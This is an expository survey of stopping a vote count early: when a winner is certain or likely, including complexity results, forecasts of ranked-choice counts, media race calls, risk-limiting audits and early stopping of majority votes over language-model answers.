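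For each target g, the method asks every voter for their top 2g candidates, after which at most 2g − 1 candidates can still reach the target. It takes these candidates one at a time and questions voters who have not yet named that candidate. It stops when every voter has placed the candidate or the candidate can no longer reach the target. If any candidates reach the target, the one with the most points wins. If no candidate reaches the last target, the method asks for full rankings.

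Asking for full rankings is not too wasteful at that stage, because proving that a candidate whose average place g is far from first has won takes many questions even if the rankings are already known. Before any questions, a rival could have n(m − 1) points. Each question lowers that maximum by at most one point, and the maximum has to fall to the winner's n(m − g) points, so at least n(g − 1) questions are necessary.

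These guarantees matter mainly for very long lists of candidates. With m candidates, the proven bound for MultiscaleScore is 20√m times the minimum, while asking for full rankings never requires more than m times the minimum under Borda, so the bound is an improvement only with more than 400 candidates. The bound for LevelPruning grows faster but has smaller constants, and becomes useful at about 50 candidates.

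Nobody knows whether some method keeps the ratio below a constant under Borda, but any such constant would have to be at least 3. Suppose 20 voters rank the candidates a, b, c and 10 rank them b, c, a, so that a and b tie at 40 points. If one voter then swaps their last two candidates, a becomes the sole winner. An organiser who asks for that voter's second choice last has to ask 60 questions, although 22 would have been enough. With more voters, the ratio approaches 3.

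### Where the guarantee fails

LevelPruning's guarantee extends to *concave* scoring rules, under which the drop in points from one place to the next never gets smaller further down the ranking. The guarantee is weaker when the drop from first to second place is a smaller share of the drop from first to last. Under Borda, that share is 1/(m − 1). If the points fall by 1, 3, 5 and so on, the share is 1/(m − 1)², and the guarantee is weaker than the one for asking voters for full rankings.

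Under veto, first and second place are worth the same, and the guarantee no longer applies. Since veto is k-approval with k = m − 1, no method can have a ratio below m − 1. The theorem also doesn't cover the harmonic rule, which gives scores of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because the drops between successive scores get smaller and the rule is therefore not concave.

For rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, Shah and Yu prove that every method's ratio grows in proportion to m. In their construction with 100 voters and 20 candidates, 49 voters rank w first. Another 47 put w and c in the last two places, and only two of these prefer w to c, which gives w a 51 to 49 majority over c. An organiser who reaches those two voters last has to ask at least 46 voters about 19 places each, a total of at least 874 questions, when 131 would have been enough in hindsight.

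LevelPruning usually performs better on real elections than in the worst case. Shah and Yu tested it on complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, using at least 7,000 elections for each rule. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and did not clearly rise with the number of candidates. It was somewhat lower under Borda and higher under veto.

Leaving out voters reduced the number of answers needed noticeably more under Borda than under Copeland, maximin or the harmonic rule. It made no difference under plurality, veto or a rule where each voter approves the top half of their ranking. Under Copeland and maximin, the shortest certificates often left out voters who ranked the winner low and used a few answers from supporters, who place the winner above many rivals.

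### Sorting candidates into groups

In a committee election, the exact order of the candidates matters less than who is near the top. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) studies questions in which a voter sorts candidates into ranked groups of given sizes, such as a better half and a worse half. The aim is to match the committee that k-Borda would elect, meaning the k candidates with the highest Borda totals.

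In the simulations, splitting the candidates into groups and then splitting those groups again gave the best balance between effort and accuracy. But the method works with a fixed budget and doesn't continue until there is a necessary winner, so it may choose the wrong committee.

The comparison also depends on how one measures effort, and Zimet and colleagues consider several formulas. Suppose one question asks a voter for the favourite of four candidates and another asks for the best two. A formula that counts the candidates in the question gives 4 for both. One that counts only the candidates the voter has to pick out gives 1 and 2. A third, which assigns more effort to additional groups and to more even splits, gives 7.5 and 8.

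### Knowing whom to ask, and when to stop

If the organiser can ask only for whole ballots, finding the smallest set of voters whose ballots prove the result can be hard, even when the organiser has correctly guessed every vote. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that this problem is NP-complete under Borda, Copeland, maximin and *approval voting*, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

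The proof for approval voting uses the same puzzle as the proof for plurality with runoff. With the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, three voters each approve w and the items in a different set, and a fourth approves only w. If the organiser asks the fourth voter and the voters for the first two sets, w has three approvals and each item has one, so the last ballot cannot change the result. If the organiser asks the voter for {3, 4, 5} instead of the voter for {4, 5, 6}, item 3 has two approvals and can still tie with w. Three ballots are enough only if two of the sets cover all six items without overlapping.

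Under plurality, the choice is easy. The organiser asks the winner's supporters first and then, if necessary, one supporter of each rival in turn.

The extended version of the paper adds voters with unequal weights. If the cost of asking also varies from voter to voter, choosing whom to ask is NP-complete even with only two candidates. With unequal weights, deciding when to stop under the single transferable vote is NP-complete even with only four candidates. Conitzer and Sandholm show that under the other rules they study, deciding when to stop requires testing only a few cases in which all the remaining voters cast the same ballot, even if their weights differ.

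### What a question gives away

When the next question depends on earlier answers, a voter who receives it can learn something about how others have voted. The voter may then gain by answering dishonestly. Conitzer and Sandholm object that this gives voters who answer late an unfair advantage and can lead to a worse choice for the group.

In one of their examples, three voters use approval voting, with ties broken at random. Voter 1 is equally likely to approve only a or only c. Voter 2 is equally likely to approve only c or both b and c. To voter 3, a win for a is worth 1, a win for b is worth 1/4 and a win for c is worth nothing. An honest voter approves only candidates worth at least 1/2, so voter 3 should approve only a. Approving b as well makes a difference only if voter 2 has approved b and c:

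| Voter 1 approves | Voter 3 approves only a | Voter 3 approves a and b |
|---|---|---|
| a | a wins, worth 1 | a and b tie, worth 5/8 |
| c | c wins, worth 0 | b and c tie, worth 1/8 |

If everyone votes at once, voter 3 does better by being honest, averaging 1/2 against 3/8 for lying. But the quickest procedure asks voter 1 first, then voter 3 if the answer was a, or voter 2 if it was c. If voters 1 and 2 both approve only c, the vote ends without voter 3 being asked. So if voter 3 is asked last, voter 1 must have approved c and voter 2 both b and c. Voter 3 then does better by falsely approving b, and only has to know how many people answered earlier to work this out.

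When voters are asked for whole ballots, the remedy is to let them learn nothing except that it is their turn. They then have no new information to act on, and Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the possible equilibria are the same as when everyone votes at once. (In an equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own strategy.) This secrecy is difficult in practice, because voters can guess how many people have already answered from when they are asked.

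Smaller questions can reveal information about other voters' ballots even if voters don't know their place in the order. In another example, voter 1 approves either a and b or b and c. Voter 2 values a at 1, b at 3/4 and c at 0, and does best on average by honestly approving a and b. The quickest procedure asks voter 1 about a. If the answer is yes, it asks voter 2 about a first, and otherwise about b first. If voter 2 is asked about a first, they can therefore infer that voter 1 approves a and b. Voter 2 can then make a win outright, instead of tying with b, by not approving b.

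To prevent this, Conitzer and Sandholm propose basing each voter's next question only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other people's answers may still determine whether that question is asked. Voters can then plan all their answers in advance, as if filling in a full ballot. An answer counts only if the organiser asks for it, so being asked gives a voter no reason to change the plan. The restriction can make questioning less efficient.

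Next-best questions meet this condition, even if the organiser leaves out some voters, because the next question is always the same. The method for the single transferable vote does not, because asking for a favourite among the remaining candidates reveals who has been eliminated. The organiser could instead keep asking for the next favourite until the voter names a remaining candidate, but voters would then have to answer more questions.

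## When nobody is yet certain to win

Suppose A has 47 votes, B has 43 and ten ballots are outstanding. A has not won yet, because B could get all ten and finish with 53. Both candidates are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. Most counts stay in this state until near the end. People who must report or act on the count before then need something weaker than certainty, such as a probability or a limit on how badly a choice could turn out.

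### The chance of winning

A wins alone if at least four of the ten ballots go to A, and ties if exactly three do. If each ballot is equally likely to go to either candidate, independently of the others, then all 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill in the ten ballots are equally likely. A gets fewer than four votes in 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them, so A wins alone with probability 848/1,024, or about 0.83.

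The figure can be very different if all ten ballots come from one district. If each ballot there has a 70 per cent chance of going to B, A's chance falls to 0.35. If we know instead that the district leans strongly one way, but not which way, each ballot still has an even chance of going to B. But the ten tend to agree, so a large majority for B is more likely.

| Assumption about the ten ballots | A wins alone | Tie | B wins alone |
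|---|---|---|---|
| Even and independent | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 70 per cent chance of B on each | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| District leans 80–20, equally likely to A or to B | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| All ten vote alike, equally likely for A or for B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The counted votes are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from what we assume about the ballots nobody has seen.

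Treating all completions as equally likely is also an assumption, though it may look neutral. Adding a third candidate, C, who has no votes so far and cannot win, changes A's chance of winning alone. If the ten ballots are equally likely to go to A, B or C, that chance rises from 0.83 to 0.91, because B gets fewer of them on average.

### Computing the chance

*Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination* (Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski, 2010) defines a candidate's chance of winning as the share of possible completions of the vote in which that candidate wins. When only whole ballots are missing, this share can be computed in polynomial time under plurality, veto, k-approval for any fixed k, plurality with runoff, and knockout contests with a fixed bracket.

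Counting the winning completions is much harder when the ballots are partly filled rankings. Bachrach and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard under plurality and veto, even if each ballot leaves only one pair of candidates unordered. Their proof for plurality starts from a list of workers, an equal number of jobs, and the jobs each worker can do. Every worker and every job becomes a candidate, and each suitable pair becomes a ballot with those two in the top two places, in an unknown order.

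The complete ballots ensure that another candidate, p, wins alone only if every worker loses first place on at least one ballot and no job gains more than one first place. Since there are as many jobs as workers, each worker must lose first place on exactly one ballot, each to a different job. The completions in which p wins alone therefore correspond one to one with the ways of giving each worker a different suitable job. Finding one such assignment, if any exists, is easy, but counting them all is #P-complete.

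*On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2012) gives each voter a list of possible rankings with a probability for each, based for example on past votes, so completions need not be equally likely. It treats voters as independent. Its algorithm adds one voter at a time and keeps a table of the possible totals and their probabilities. Many combinations of ballots produce the same totals, so the table is far shorter than a list of completions.

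For a fixed number of candidates, this takes polynomial time. With 8 GB of memory, the program could handle 1,100 voters with four candidates or 100 voters with seven, under plurality with two possible votes per voter. Hazon and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard under plurality, k-approval, Borda, Copeland and Bucklin when the number of candidates is not fixed.

The most likely winner can also depend on the voting rule. In one example with three voters and four candidates, the favourite under plurality has a 73 per cent chance of winning, but a different candidate is the favourite under Borda, with a 70 per cent chance.

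### Estimating it by sampling

An approximate answer is much easier to get. A computer can fill in the unknown parts at random many times and record how often the candidate wins. Bachrach and colleagues show that

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

samples are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at least 1 − δ. To be within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 samples, however many voters there are. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many samples.

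Even if candidate c wins in every sample, c may not be a necessary winner. If c loses in one completion out of 10,000, there is a 16 per cent chance that c wins in all 18,445 samples.

An error of one percentage point is small if the true chance is 40 per cent, but not if it is one in a million. *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections* (Kenig and Kimelfeld, 2019) therefore studies multiplicative estimates, whose error is at most a chosen percentage of the true value. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can estimate the chance of winning this closely under every positional scoring rule. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true chance is zero, so we could use it to tell whether a candidate is a possible winner, a problem that is NP-complete under rules such as Borda.

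Kenig and Kimelfeld give an efficient multiplicative method for estimating the chance of losing. This is the more useful of the two for someone deciding whether to stop a count, because it can distinguish a leader with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing from one with a one-in-a-million chance. The method works if all completions are equally likely, and also under some models in which rankings close to a reference ranking are more likely.

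### Forecasting an instant-runoff count

Jelvani and Marian's search finds which candidates can still win a ranked-choice election, but not how likely each is to do so. Kapoor and Staecker (2024), in *Ahead of the Count*, add probabilities. For each possible ranking, the user supplies a probability distribution for the number of ballots that will have it. The algorithm then works through the rounds:

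1. For each candidate, combine the distributions of all the rankings that start with that candidate. This gives a distribution for the candidate's first-round total.
2. Compute each candidate's probability of having the lowest total.
3. For each possible elimination, remove the candidate from the rankings, merge those that have become identical, and repeat.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each elimination order, and add up the results for each winner.

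Kapoor and Staecker tried this on the 2022 race for Alaska's House District 18, using half of the roughly 2,100 ballots. David Nelson led Cliff Groh by 391 first choices to 383, and Lyn Franks had 222. Most of Franks's voters who gave a second choice had named Groh. The forecast gave Groh a 72.1 per cent chance of winning, Nelson 25.3 and Franks 2.6, and Groh did win.

The calculation treats the numbers of ballots with different rankings as independent, which they can't be if the total is fixed. In the District 18 forecast, 1,275 ballots naming only Nelson and 1,050 ranking Groh first and Franks second each have a small probability. The method allows both to happen at once, although together they would exceed the number of ballots cast. Kapoor and Staecker also expect similar candidates' totals to rise and fall together, and they call their model a first step.

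Computing time limits the method to about five candidates. On an ordinary laptop, a forecast took half a second with four candidates, 14 seconds with five and about five minutes with six, because the number of possible rankings grows quickly.

Kapoor and Staecker do not say how high a probability has to be before anyone should announce a winner. In their simulation of Alaska's 2022 Senate race, Lisa Murkowski had a 92.7 per cent chance of winning after 2.5 per cent of the votes had been counted. When they counted the precincts in other orders, her opponent Kelly Tshibaka sometimes looked strong early but then lost her lead.

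The same method can estimate whether a recount will change the result. In House District 15, Thomas McKay won the final round by seven votes, and the forecast gave him a 92.9 per cent chance of keeping his win. He won the recount by nine. In Senate District E, Roselynn Cacy missed the final round by 14 votes and asked for a recount, but the forecast gave her no chance of winning because she would have lost clearly to either opponent.

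### How often a confident forecast is wrong

A larger test comes from the 2020 state election in Bihar, India, where officials counted the votes in each of 243 constituencies in 25 to 51 rounds. Deb, Roy and Das (2021), in *Modeling a sequence of multinomial data with randomly varying probabilities*, assume that each candidate's share varies from round to round around a fixed level. Their Bayesian method starts with a guess based on the previous election and updates it after each round.

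They declared a winner once at least half the votes were in, the leader's estimated chance of winning was at least 99.5 per cent, and the predicted margin was at least 5 per cent of the votes remaining.

When Deb and colleagues waited for at least half the votes to be counted, they called the right winner in 227 constituencies and the wrong one in 14, and left two undecided. They needed 58 per cent of the votes on average. When they lowered the minimum to 30 per cent, they got 216 right. The winner and runner-up averaged about 43 and 33 per cent of the vote. With those shares and a random counting order, a candidate becomes certain to win only after about 91 per cent of the votes are counted.

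The saving is large, but the stated confidence was far too high. A 0.5 per cent chance of error per call would lead to about one mistake in 241 calls, and there were 14.

The order of counting seems to be one reason for the method's mistakes. In the constituency of Baisi, the method picked the wrong winner with nearly 55 per cent of the votes in, although the final margin was 16,312 votes. When Deb and colleagues shuffled the rounds at random, it picked the right winner 99.97 per cent of the time. They conclude that the real order was probably not random. Mistakes were also more common in close races, with nine of the 14 occurring in the 52 constituencies with margins below 5,000 votes.

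Their simulations point to the same weakness. With a ten-point gap between the top two candidates and identical odds in every round, the method was always right. When the odds varied and the candidates' variations were linked, it was right 68 per cent of the time, wrong 16.5 per cent of the time and undecided the rest of the time.

### What it means to call a race

In the United States, no national body announces election results on the night, so people rely on news organisations to *call* races, or declare winners before the count is complete. The best known is the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. Sweedler (2025) writes in *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* that the AP considers whether there is "any circumstance in which the trailing candidate can catch up", and that its calls are not predictions.

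Taken literally, that is the test for a necessary winner, but AP also considers how the outstanding ballots are likely to split, based on where they come from and whether people voted by mail or in person. AP called Arizona's 2024 Senate race for Ruben Gallego when he led Kari Lake by nearly 73,000 votes, with an estimated 181,000 outstanding. If all of those had gone to Lake, she would have won by about 108,000.

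ABC News' *Why AP called the Arizona Senate race for Ruben Gallego* explains that Lake needed to win about seven in ten of the remaining ballots. Most of them were from two counties where she had been getting about 46 and 38 per cent. That is strong evidence, but it rules out a Lake victory only if the last ballots resembled the earlier ones.

AP calls some races as the polls close, before officials have released any votes, as it did for Donald Trump in Arkansas in 2024. Many such calls are for uncontested elections (WBUR, 2024), where the only candidate is a necessary winner before anyone votes. The Arkansas race was contested, so AP based that call on other evidence.

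AP describes an undecided race as "too early to call" if officials are still counting a substantial number of votes. The race may be "too close to call" if there is no clear winner even after all but the provisional and late absentee ballots are in. A week after the November 2026 elections, more than a dozen important races were still too early to call, according to PBS News' *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026).

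Calls are sometimes wrong. On election night in 2018, AP called California's 21st congressional district for David Valadao, who then led TJ Cox by about 4,400 votes. His lead shrank as officials counted thousands of mail-in and other ballots. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that AP withdrew the call on November 26, when Cox moved ahead by 436 votes.

Decision Desk HQ, which analyses elections, made a similar mistake in a 2026 Democratic primary in New Jersey. It called the race for Tom Malinowski, then withdrew the call when Analilia Mejia overtook him. Mediaite's *Decision Desk HQ RETRACTS New Jersey Democratic Primary Call as Race Tightens* reports that late election-day votes from Morris County favoured Mejia by 20 to 30 points, a swing of 65 points from the absentee vote. The outstanding votes were alike and differed from the ones already counted, which is the risk in the example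 with ten ballots from one district.

In another 2018 withdrawal, with a different cause, AP retracted its call for Mark Harris in North Carolina's 9th district when state officials delayed certification to investigate allegations of fraud, according to Roll Call's *AP Retracts Call for Republican in North Carolina’s 9th District* (2018). A necessary-winner test would not guard against this either, because it assumes the counted ballots are valid.

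### Checking a result with a random sample

Even after a full count, the announced winner may be wrong because a machine misread ballots or someone added the totals incorrectly. A *risk-limiting audit* checks the announced result against a random sample of the paper ballots. It either confirms the result or leads to a full hand count that corrects any mistake. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected. Ek, Stark and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* that such an audit never changes a correct result.

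*RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) describes a standard method for auditing plurality elections. Suppose the announced result is 55 per cent for A and 45 per cent for B, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the number by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 for each ballot for A and by 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 for each ballot for B. If the number reaches 1/0.05 = 20, they confirm A's win.

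To see why this keeps the risk to at most 5 per cent, suppose A did not win. At most half the ballots are then for A, so the average multiplier is at most (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1. Ek and colleagues compare this to a gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot borrow, and plays games that are fair or unfavourable. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20.

Blom and colleagues give a formula that predicts how many ballots the auditors will need if the announced result is accurate. The next table compares these predictions, at a 5 per cent risk limit, with how much of a randomly ordered count of 100,000 ballots must be completed before the winner is certain.

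| Announced result | Ballots in the audit, on average | Ballots until the winner is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 150 | about 83,000 |
| 55–45 | about 610 | about 91,000 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | about 98,000 |

The audit needs far fewer ballots because it accepts a small risk of error, and because random selection makes the sample representative. The first few hundred ballots to arrive on election night can't replace that sample because they aren't randomly selected. The audit also needs an announced result to check, so it usually follows a complete count rather than making one unnecessary.

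A necessary-winner test allows for anything the uncounted ballots might contain, but it assumes that officials have read the counted ones correctly. An audit checks that reading, provided the paper ballots are genuine and complete.

A 5 per cent risk limit means that if the announced winner is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the error. This is different from the chance that a confirmed winner is wrong, which also depends on how often such errors happen. A *Bayesian audit*, which Blom and colleagues describe as an alternative, estimates the probability that the announced winner lost, but the auditors first have to assume how likely different sets of ballots are.

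In ranked-choice elections, auditors must rule out every elimination order that would produce a different winner. There are 18 such orders with four candidates and 600 with six. Blom and colleagues reduce the work by using the electronic ballot records to find a few statements that, if true, together prove who won, such as "A has more votes than B once C is out". The auditors then test only those statements. Ek and colleagues study a method that doesn't need electronic records, in which the auditors choose what to test as the sample grows.

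### Choosing the smallest possible shortfall

If a group has to choose before the last votes arrive and has no good basis for assigning probabilities to them, it can use *minimax regret*. Under a rule that gives each candidate a score, the regret of choosing c in a particular completion of the votes is the winner's score minus c's. The group chooses the candidate whose largest regret over all completions is smallest.

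If A has 47 votes and B has 43, choosing A can fall short by at most six votes, which happens if all ten remaining ballots go to B. Choosing B can fall short by 14, so A is the minimax-regret choice. For positional scoring rules, Xia and Conitzer's method finds each rival's largest possible lead over a candidate c, and the largest of these leads is c's maximum regret. If no rival can get ahead of c, that regret is zero and c is a necessary co-winner.

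A necessary winner is therefore always a minimax-regret choice. But Lang reports that a minimax-regret choice may not even be a possible winner, a surprising result that Lu and Boutilier published in 2011.

For example, 14 people are choosing a meeting date by plurality. Date x has four votes, and a and b have three each. The last four people have ruled out x but have not yet chosen between a and b.

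| Last four votes, a–b | Final votes for a, b, x | Shortfall of a | Shortfall of b | Shortfall of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 7, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3–1 | 6, 4, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2–2 | 5, 5, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 4, 6, 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0–4 | 3, 7, 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Date x cannot win, because a or b will get at least two of the last four votes and finish with five or more. But minimax regret selects x, because x can finish at most three votes behind the winner, while a and b can each finish four behind.

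Whether x is a sensible choice depends on what the group wants. Choosing x best protects against a large shortfall, but x cannot win. If each of the last four people is equally likely to choose a or b, independently of the others, x falls short by 1.75 votes on average, while a and b each fall short by 0.75.

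## Stopping a vote among AI model answers

A language model's output is partly random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Many systems therefore query one model several times, or several models once each, and return the most common answer. With a single model, this is called *self-consistency*. Voting helps when a model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong answer.

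Each vote is a *call*, one complete run of a model, so a vote that cannot change the result wastes computation. The amount of computation depends on the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on five sets of test questions. The best single model got 84.8 per cent right on average and used 468 tokens per question. Nine answers from repeated sampling raised accuracy to 85.8 per cent. One answer from each of nine different models raised it to 87.0 per cent but used 7,381 tokens per question, almost sixteen times as many as the single model.

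### An exact rule for nine models

EMS, short for "Efficient Majority-then-Stopping", applies the plurality test to models. After t of N models have answered, let m₁ be the votes for the leading answer and m₂ the votes for the runner-up. EMS stops when

m₁ > m₂ + (N − t).

A plurality count can never end before half the votes are in, so EMS starts by calling five of the nine models at once. If all five agree, it stops, because the other four can't outvote them. If they split 4–1, it calls a sixth. Another vote for the leader makes the count 5–1 with three models left, and EMS stops because the runner-up can reach at most four votes.

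EMS first calls the models that agreed most often with the final answer on similar earlier questions. It has no information about whether those final answers were correct, so a model that was right when the others were wrong moves down the order.

On average, EMS needed 5.84 calls instead of nine and used 4,123 tokens, 44 per cent fewer than the full vote, with the same average accuracy. Most of the saving in calls came from the stopping rule, which needed only 6.32 calls when the models came in random order. EMS's ordering made more difference to tokens, cutting them from 5,121 to 4,123. Calling only five random models took about as much computation as EMS, but accuracy dropped to 85.6 per cent.

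Harder questions took more votes. Five votes were enough for 90 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, but for only a third of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

### Why the accuracy still moved

An exact rule should return the same answer as the full vote every time. Yet on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, EMS scored 90.50 per cent and the full vote 90.37. With 1,474 questions, that is a difference of two. (The published average is 87.01 for both methods, although the five scores average 87.03 for EMS and 87.00 for the full vote.)

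Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but ties could be responsible. EMS never stops while a tie is possible, so on questions that end in a tie it calls all nine models and then has to break the tie. If it does so by choosing the answer it received first, the order of the calls can change the winner.

Ties cannot explain another of their results, though. They report that EMS stopped early with a wrong answer when the full vote was right on one question from the algebra test AQuA and seven of the 198 questions in GPQA. When the stopping condition holds, a full vote on the same nine answers always produces the same winner as the early stop, without a tie. So either some models answered differently in the two runs, or the program did not follow the stated rule.

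EMS and the full vote nevertheless both scored 70.20 per cent on GPQA. If both comparisons used the same full vote, EMS must also have correctly answered at least seven questions that the full vote got wrong. Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that early stopping did not change the answers. A better check is to store every answer from one run and apply both rules to them.

### Which answers can still win

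Li and Li ran that check, using a framework that follows each answer through the vote. They fix the total number of calls and the order for breaking ties, then calculate the fewest further votes that an answer y needs to win. If v(y) is the number of votes for y so far, this is the largest value, over all rivals a, of

v(a) − v(y) + δ,

where δ is 1 if a wins ties against y and 0 otherwise. The minimum is never below zero, and it is at least one for an answer that has not yet appeared. An answer can still win exactly when its minimum is no larger than the number of calls left. For example, if the correct answer has one vote and a wrong one has five, the correct answer needs four more votes, or five if it loses ties. With three calls left, it is out.

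The answers that can still win are the possible winners, and their number can only shrink as calls come in. Once only one remains, it is a necessary winner and the result is *locked*.

Because the tie-break is known, the vote can stop one call earlier than under the EMS rule. In a vote of 16, eight identical answers are enough if that answer wins ties against all others, whereas the EMS rule requires nine.

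The correct answer may lose any chance of winning before the vote is decided. With counts of 6, 5 and 1 and four calls left, the third answer cannot win, but either of the other two still can. If the third answer is correct, the vote is already certain to return a wrong answer, although which one is still undecided.

Li and Li studied when correct answers can no longer win. Five small models each answered 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro in two separate votes of 16 calls each, giving 2,000 votes. The correct answer appeared in 1,384 votes and won 831 of them. It lost the other 553, but it appeared too late to win in only 74 of those. In 287 it could have won but never led, and in 192 it led at some point and then lost.

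The pattern was similar with other models and tasks. In each group of 16-call votes, 81 to 98 per cent of the correct answers that lost could still have won when they first appeared. Most lost because later calls kept repeating a wrong answer or did not repeat the correct one often enough.

### Failed calls and unseen answers

Some calls produce no usable vote, for example when the model reaches its length limit before answering. Li and Li treat such a call as an abstention, which uses up one of the 16 calls and adds no vote. The lock test remains safe because a future failed call, like a future void ballot, cannot reduce the leader's margin. If no call has produced a valid answer yet, the vote has to continue.

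Multiple-choice questions have a known list of answers, but on a maths problem the tenth call may return an answer that no earlier call gave. A new answer starts with no votes and can gain at most one from each remaining call. For open questions, Li and Li therefore also require the leader to have more votes than there are calls left.

This extra condition delays the lock by at most one call. Suppose the first eight of 16 calls all return "12". An unseen answer could still collect eight votes and perhaps win the tie, so the system makes a ninth call. Whatever that call returns, "12" has at least eight votes and only seven calls remain.

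The system also has to decide in advance which answers count as the same. In one set of maths problems, Li and Li count 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as one answer but keep 1/3 and 0.333 apart. If someone merged two answers after the vote had stopped, their combined total might overtake the supposed winner's. Changing the weights of earlier votes would cause the same problem. The system can safely use earlier answers to choose the next model, because the test already allows for any answer that model could give.

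### What the exact rule saves

On the 2,000 MMLU-Pro votes, the lock test saved 28.35 per cent of the calls. On 5,000 votes about school maths problems generated from templates, it saved 30.26 per cent. No output changed in either set. About 9 per cent of the MMLU-Pro votes and 12 per cent of the maths votes needed all 16 calls. Waiting until one answer had more than half of the 16 votes would also have left every output unchanged, but it would have saved only 22 per cent of the calls on MMLU-Pro.

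An exact rule can save at most half the calls, and it comes closest to that limit when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Qwen3-14B came close to this best case on 100 maths problems, answering each one 32 times in two separate runs, with long written reasoning. The test saved 45 per cent of the calls but only 42 per cent of the tokens, because problems with longer answers tended to lock later.

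Fewer calls do not always mean a faster answer. In one experiment, sending all 16 calls at once was 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as sending them in groups of four and checking for a lock after each group. On AQuA, however, EMS took 14 seconds per question while its full vote took 26, because the full vote had to wait for the slowest of nine different models.

### Stopping when the result is only likely

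A system can save more calls if it accepts a small risk of changing the result. *Early-stopping self-consistency* (ESC), a 2024 method, stops when a block of consecutive calls all give the same answer. Such agreement predicts the full result less reliably when the vote is close. Suppose a model answers A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. If the first four answers in a 16-call vote are all B, ESC with blocks of four stops and returns B. The other twelve calls would have put A ahead about 13 per cent of the time and produced a tie another 17 per cent.

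*Adaptive-consistency* (ASC) compares the counts of the two leading answers and stops when there is, say, a 95 per cent probability that the model is more likely to give the leader than the runner-up. The calculation assumes that the calls are independent and gives neither answer an initial advantage. Three identical answers then give a probability of 1 − 1/2⁴, or 93.75 per cent, and four give 96.9 per cent, so ASC stops after four.

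A third approach estimates how often the model gives each answer, uses those estimates to calculate the chance that the remaining calls will change the winner, and stops when that chance is small enough. Li and Li applied all these rules to the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro votes:

| Stopping rule | Calls saved | Answers changed, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lock | 28.4% | 0 |
| ESC, blocks of eight | 15.3% | 0 |
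| ESC, blocks of four | 37.2% | 9 |
| ASC, 99% confidence | 25.4% | 0 |
| ASC, 95% confidence | 40.8% | 6 |
| Estimated chance of a change at most 0.5% | 55.8% | 42 |
| Estimated chance of a change at most 5% | 72.5% | 157 |
| Estimated chance of a change at most 20% | 83.4% | 352 |

The cautious versions of ESC and ASC changed no results here, but they saved less than the exact rule, which guarantees that no result changes. The estimated chances were too optimistic at the stricter settings, where a limit of 0.5 per cent should have allowed about ten changes but there were 42. A few votes are not enough to show how often a model gives its rarer answers.

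Those 42 changes reduced the number of correct answers by only one, because some replaced a wrong answer with a correct one and others replaced one wrong answer with another. Someone who cares only about average accuracy might accept the changes, but they matter more to someone who has to reproduce a particular decision.

Statistical rules do best when a model's answers are nearly unanimous. On the problems that Qwen3-14B answered 32 times, the statistical rule ASC saved 78 per cent of the tokens, compared with 42 per cent for the exact rule, and changed none of the 200 results.

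### Votes that can still change

*MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops models while they are still reasoning. The system starts 512 *traces*, or separate lines of reasoning, on the same problem. Every 2,048 tokens, it prompts each unfinished trace for its current answer, then lets the trace continue unaffected.

These votes can still change, so the exact test doesn't apply. Each switch from the leader to a rival cuts the lead over that rival by two. MARS estimates how likely each trace is to switch and assumes that any switch will go to the answer that hurts the leader most.

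Suppose 300 unfinished traces support the leader, 150 support a rival and 62 support other answers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of switching. In the worst case, the lead over the rival shrinks on average by

0.1 × (2 × 300 + 62 − 150) = 51.2 votes.

The rule subtracts the 150 because the leader benefits when the rival's supporters switch. To keep the risk of a changed result below 5 per cent, it adds a safety margin of √(2 × 512 × ln(512/0.05)), or about 97.2 votes. The lead of 150 is just above the total of 148.4, so MARS may stop. If each trace had an 11 per cent chance of switching, MARS would have to continue.

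The guarantee assumes that the system knows the true switching probabilities and that traces switch independently. The version Chen and colleagues tested lacks this guarantee because it estimates the probabilities from 16 finished traces per problem, leaves out the safety margin and assumes a milder worst case. It saved 25 to 47 per cent of the tokens on competition maths problems, and its accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points below the full vote's. They do not report how many answers changed.

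A stable lead is a much worse signal at this stage. On one problem, 89 per cent of the traces supported a wrong answer at first, and the correct answer overtook it later. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that stops when the leader has stayed the same for three checks and drops traces that keep disagreeing. It was 6 to 45 percentage points less accurate than the full vote.

### Declining to answer

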